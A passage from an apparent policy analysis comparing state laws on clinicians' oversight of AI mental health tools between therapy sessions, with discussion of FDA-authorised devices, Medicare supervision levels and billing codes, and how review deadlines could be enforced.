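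A cautious Vermont therapist treating the patient with panic disorder could approve the steps of the exposure exercise on Tuesday and read the conversation on Thursday morning. This would satisfy every interpretation except the strictest. If he approved the app once and never looked at a log, he would be relying entirely on the generous interpretation.

The House had wanted a more detailed law. *Side by Side Summary* (McLinn, 2026) lists House provisions that defined consent, clinical responsibility and the kinds of support AI could give. Both the Senate version and the final act omit them. Under the act, a clinician who uses AI in a prohibited way commits unprofessional conduct, and a company that breaks the rules violates the state's Consumer Protection Act, under which both the attorney general and private parties can sue. Legislators may revisit these rules soon, because the state's AI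 advisory council must report on professionals' use of AI, with recommendations, by 15 January 2027.

Rhode Island's law covers treatment between sessions in more detail. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients "without an established relationship" in which a professional has agreed to diagnose and treat the patient and the patient has consented. This implies that AI may communicate with a patient who has such a relationship. The professional must exercise "reasonable therapeutic oversight of the patient's use of the system". The law took effect on 22 June, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

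This resembles ATA Action's proposal for Colorado, but adds the duty of oversight that the proposal lacked. The patient could therefore use a tool from her therapist at eleven on Friday night while he slept. He could wait until Tuesday to read the log only if that was reasonable, and the act includes no test for what is reasonable. Weekly reading might be reasonable for someone practising conversation skills, but would be much harder to defend for a patient who had recently attempted suicide.

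The act could be read more strictly. It defines "permitted use" of AI as administrative and supplementary support and excludes therapeutic communication from both, so a lawyer could argue that AI therapy is never permitted. But the sections that impose duties don't use the defined term, and the condition about an established relationship would be pointless if AI could never communicate with patients.

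The professional is also not responsible for "vendor-controlled system design, algorithms, or outputs". That exemption is fair to a therapist who can't inspect the model, but he may struggle to separate a patient's use of the tool from the tool's outputs. Suppose he reads on Saturday that the chatbot told his patient to stop taking her medication. The company is responsible for that output, but her decision to follow the advice is part of her use of the system, and he would surely be expected to call her.

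Rhode Island's act also covers chatbots that patients choose for themselves. If a client discloses using one, the professional may discuss it and offer guidance. The act makes the professional responsible for monitoring the client's safety, intervening when necessary and discussing the software's risks. Therapists arguably had most of these duties already, but under this wording a therapist who asks about chatbots, as Candido does, may take on duties that a therapist who never asks can avoid.

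Tennessee and Utah take a lighter approach. Tennessee's SB 1580, signed on 1 April 2026, prohibits AI systems from representing themselves as qualified mental health professionals and lets individuals sue, according to AI Law Wiki's *Maine LD 2082 AI Mental Health Ban 2026* (2026). The National Law Review reports that Utah expressly permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI. Neither rule sets a time for a treating therapist to act.

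### California's vetoed bill

California nearly adopted a law based on review and approval. SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He considered it too broad but invited a narrower version, the National Law Review reports.

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences analysed the 7 April version, which copied much of the Illinois act, including its title. It would have banned AI from detecting emotions, and from generating recommendations, diagnoses or treatment plans without a licensee's review and approval. But it allowed AI to communicate therapeutically with clients if the use complied with HIPAA and was consistent with FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. A therapist could have assigned a qualifying tool without attending the conversation,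 and the board's analysis mentions no duty to read the log.

Legislators amended the bill several times. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), by July it prohibited anyone from "offering or facilitating" psychotherapy, including through AI, except in accordance with the bill or other laws. It also banned companies from advertising psychotherapy provided through a companion chatbot.

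The argument over the bill was partly about clinicians' time. Supporters said that it kept clinicians involved in care, while opponents objected that clinicians would have to continually sign off on even routine AI activity. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools. His objection is strongest for those tools, because a person seeking care often has no clinician yet, whereas a patient with a weekly appointment already has someone who could review her exercises. The bill's supporters, who included therapists' associations and a health workers' union, also wanted to stop AI from displacing licensed professionals, the Los Angeles Times reports.

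Newsom signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the new laws require licensed providers to retain independent professional judgment when AI informs care. This makes clinicians responsible for decisions, but it doesn't establish whether they must make them during a patient's conversation with AI or may wait until the next day.

### The state laws compared

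The table covers the six states discussed here whose laws govern what a treating clinician may do with AI. The entries for Nevada and Maine rely on summaries by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences and Orrick.

| State | Clinician's duty | When the clinician must act | AI therapy between sessions | Consequences of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Keep AI out of therapeutic communication; approve AI-drafted plans | No deadline for approval | Banned | Fine of up to $10,000 per violation |
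| Nevada | Use AI only for administrative tasks; check what it compiles | No deadline for checking | Banned | Civil penalties |
| Maine | Keep AI out of therapeutic communication; approve AI-drafted plans | No deadline for approval | Banned | Board discipline; possible unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | Take part in therapeutic communication; approve AI-drafted plans | During the conversation; no deadline for approving plans | Allowed only with live participation | Board discipline |
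| Vermont | Review and approve mental health services | Not specified | Allowed if the clinician reviews and approves | Unprofessional conduct; consumer protection law for companies |
| Rhode Island | Exercise reasonable therapeutic oversight | Not specified | Allowed with an established relationship and consent | State investigation; specific penalties only for breaches of confidentiality |

In each of these states, the restrictions may not cover some self-help tools, authorised devices or research projects, so patients may still be able to use some software between sessions despite a ban on AI therapy.

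### Devices that the FDA has authorised

If the FDA authorised a chatbot to treat depression, Colorado's real-time rule would probably still apply to it. Illinois makes no exception for authorised devices. Orrick reports that Maine exempts interventions authorised by the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, so the chatbot might qualify there.

Vermont specifically allows authorised devices if a professional prescribes or recommends them. The sentence allowing this begins "This includes", so it is unclear whether the professional must still review and approve services after the prescription. If prescribing is enough, the therapist does all the required oversight before the patient starts; otherwise, the therapist has the same uncertain duty as with any other tool.

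Rhode Island's act does not apply to a tool that the FDA has "reviewed and cleared", so its duty of reasonable oversight does not cover the products most likely to function as treatment. FDA review can provide evidence that a device works when used as intended, but it can't show whether a particular patient is using it that way or getting better. A therapist would still be wise to check, and ordinary professional standards might require it.

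The FDA could also address timing for an individual device, for instance by authorising it only on prescription, with instructions on how often clinicians should review patients' data. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The committee's advice to the agency doesn't bind therapists or companies.

### Medicare's scale of supervision and its monthly payments

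Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, had to decide how close a supervisor should be long before AI therapy existed. Its rules distinguish three levels of supervision when someone other than the physician performs a service:

- **General supervision:** the physician directs the service overall but doesn't have to be present while it takes place.
- **Direct supervision:** the physician is in the office suite and immediately available to help, but doesn't have to be in the room.
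- **Personal supervision:** the physician is in the room throughout.

Medicare began accepting real-time video for direct supervision during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its rules for 2026 made this permanent for most services. The supervisor must be available by video as well as audio, so a telephone call is not enough. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole service.

Log review and clinician-directed homework resemble general supervision. On-call availability resembles direct supervision by video, since the clinician can join quickly but is doing something else until then. Colorado's rule is closest to personal supervision but stricter in one respect, because the therapist must participate actively, not just attend.

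For behavioural health, Medicare usually accepts general supervision, the lowest level. Since 2023 it has allowed staff such as counsellors to treat patients under a physician's supervision at this level. This is a useful precedent for supervising treatment from a distance, but these staff are trained, can notice that a patient is crying and can call for help. If a chatbot fails to recognise a crisis, it won't alert a supervisor.

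Medicare also pays for one form of later oversight. In 2025 it introduced billing codes for *digital mental health treatment devices*, FDA-authorised products that patients use as part of a clinician's treatment plan. G0552 covers supplying the device and teaching the patient to use it. G0553 covers the first 20 minutes a month that a clinician spends managing its use, including reviewing what the patient has entered, and G0554 covers each additional 20 minutes. The clinician must communicate interactively with the patient or caregiver at least once during the month. In 2026 Medicare extended the codes to certain devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

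One contact a month is much too slow to catch a crisis, but therapists can use the codes to bill for more frequent work. A therapist could review logs for ten minutes a week and still meet Medicare's monthly requirement. That comes to about 43 minutes a month, so two 20-minute payments would cover nearly all of it.

These codes cover only FDA-authorised devices, which excludes many of the products that companies now offer therapists. A therapist can't bill them for reading the log of an unauthorised chatbot, even though an untested tool may need more supervision. In some states, private insurers may have less freedom than Medicare to experiment. The National Law Review reports that Colorado, for example, will prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy services.

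### Which duties a state could enforce

An outright ban is the easiest rule to enforce, because a single treatment conversation between an AI system and a client is evidence of a violation, though investigators might still argue about whether the conversation was therapy. Under Colorado's rule, they must also establish whether the therapist was there. The software's records could show when he joined and what he typed. This would make his absence clear, but how much participation counts as "active" is debatable.

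"Reasonable therapeutic oversight" is much harder to judge. An investigator would have to decide how often a therapist should have read a particular patient's log, and what the therapist should have noticed and done. Licensing boards already judge whether treatment was reasonable, so they could judge oversight too, but like a court in a negligence case, they would have few established standards to apply.

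Lunner told Maine's legislators that licensing boards are not experts in AI and would probably rely on standards from national professional associations. If those associations recommended how soon to answer alerts and how often to read logs, boards in Vermont and Rhode Island could use the recommendations to interpret their states' vague wording. Without such standards, therapists might learn what counts as reasonable only after a board disciplines someone.

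A more practical problem is that boards learn of many violations through complaints. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences had received a few complaints about AI in the year before its analysis. One therapist had used AI to write notes although the client had refused consent, another had accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI system, and a third had used AI to guide a session. A patient may discover any of these, but she is much less likely to discover that nobody read her log unless something goes wrong.

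The board expected SB 903 to produce about 150 more complaints a year and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. Working half of a 2,080-hour year, the analyst would have 1,040 hours, or about seven hours per complaint. Reading a year of one patient's AI conversations would take more than nine hours, assuming 45 minutes of use a week and the reading speed used earlier for therapists. An investigator therefore could not routinely read all of a patient's conversations to decide whether the therapist had missed something.

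Checking a deadline would take far less time. If a law required a therapist to open each log within one working day, the software could record when he opened it, and an investigator could compare that time with the deadline in a few minutes. This wouldn't prove that he read the log carefully, but a therapist who joins a conversation live can also be answering his email. A minimum standard for later review could therefore be nearly as easy to enforce as a requirement to attend live, provided legislators wrote it as a deadline and required companies to keep the records.

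California has adopted a deadline of this kind for ordinary customer service. AB 1609, which Newsom signed two days before he vetoed SB 903, requires large businesses with chatbots to make a good-faith effort to connect customers to a human within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. Holland & Knight reports fines of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. A therapy rule would need to provide cover at night and include patients in danger who don't ask for help. Still, the law shows that legislators can specify how quickly a person must respond without requiring that person to be present from the start.

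Someone must also be accountable if a deadline is missed. Lunner's department can discipline the people it licenses but has no jurisdiction over the technology. This is a problem when a company's software fails to deliver an alert, or when a company chooses the tool and employs the people who read the logs. The April version of SB 903 made employers responsible for the legal use of AI that they required or authorised, while licensees remained responsible for using it appropriately. That division is sensible, but the California Board of Behavioral Sciences could not tell who would have jurisdiction over employers. It was also unclear which of four boards would handle a chatbot that provided restricted services without naming a profession.

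Vermont avoids part of this difficulty by letting its attorney general and private parties sue companies under consumer protection law. Rhode Island could set deadlines without a new act because its law authorises the state's health and human services office to write regulations. The office could, for example, set shorter reading intervals for higher-risk patients.
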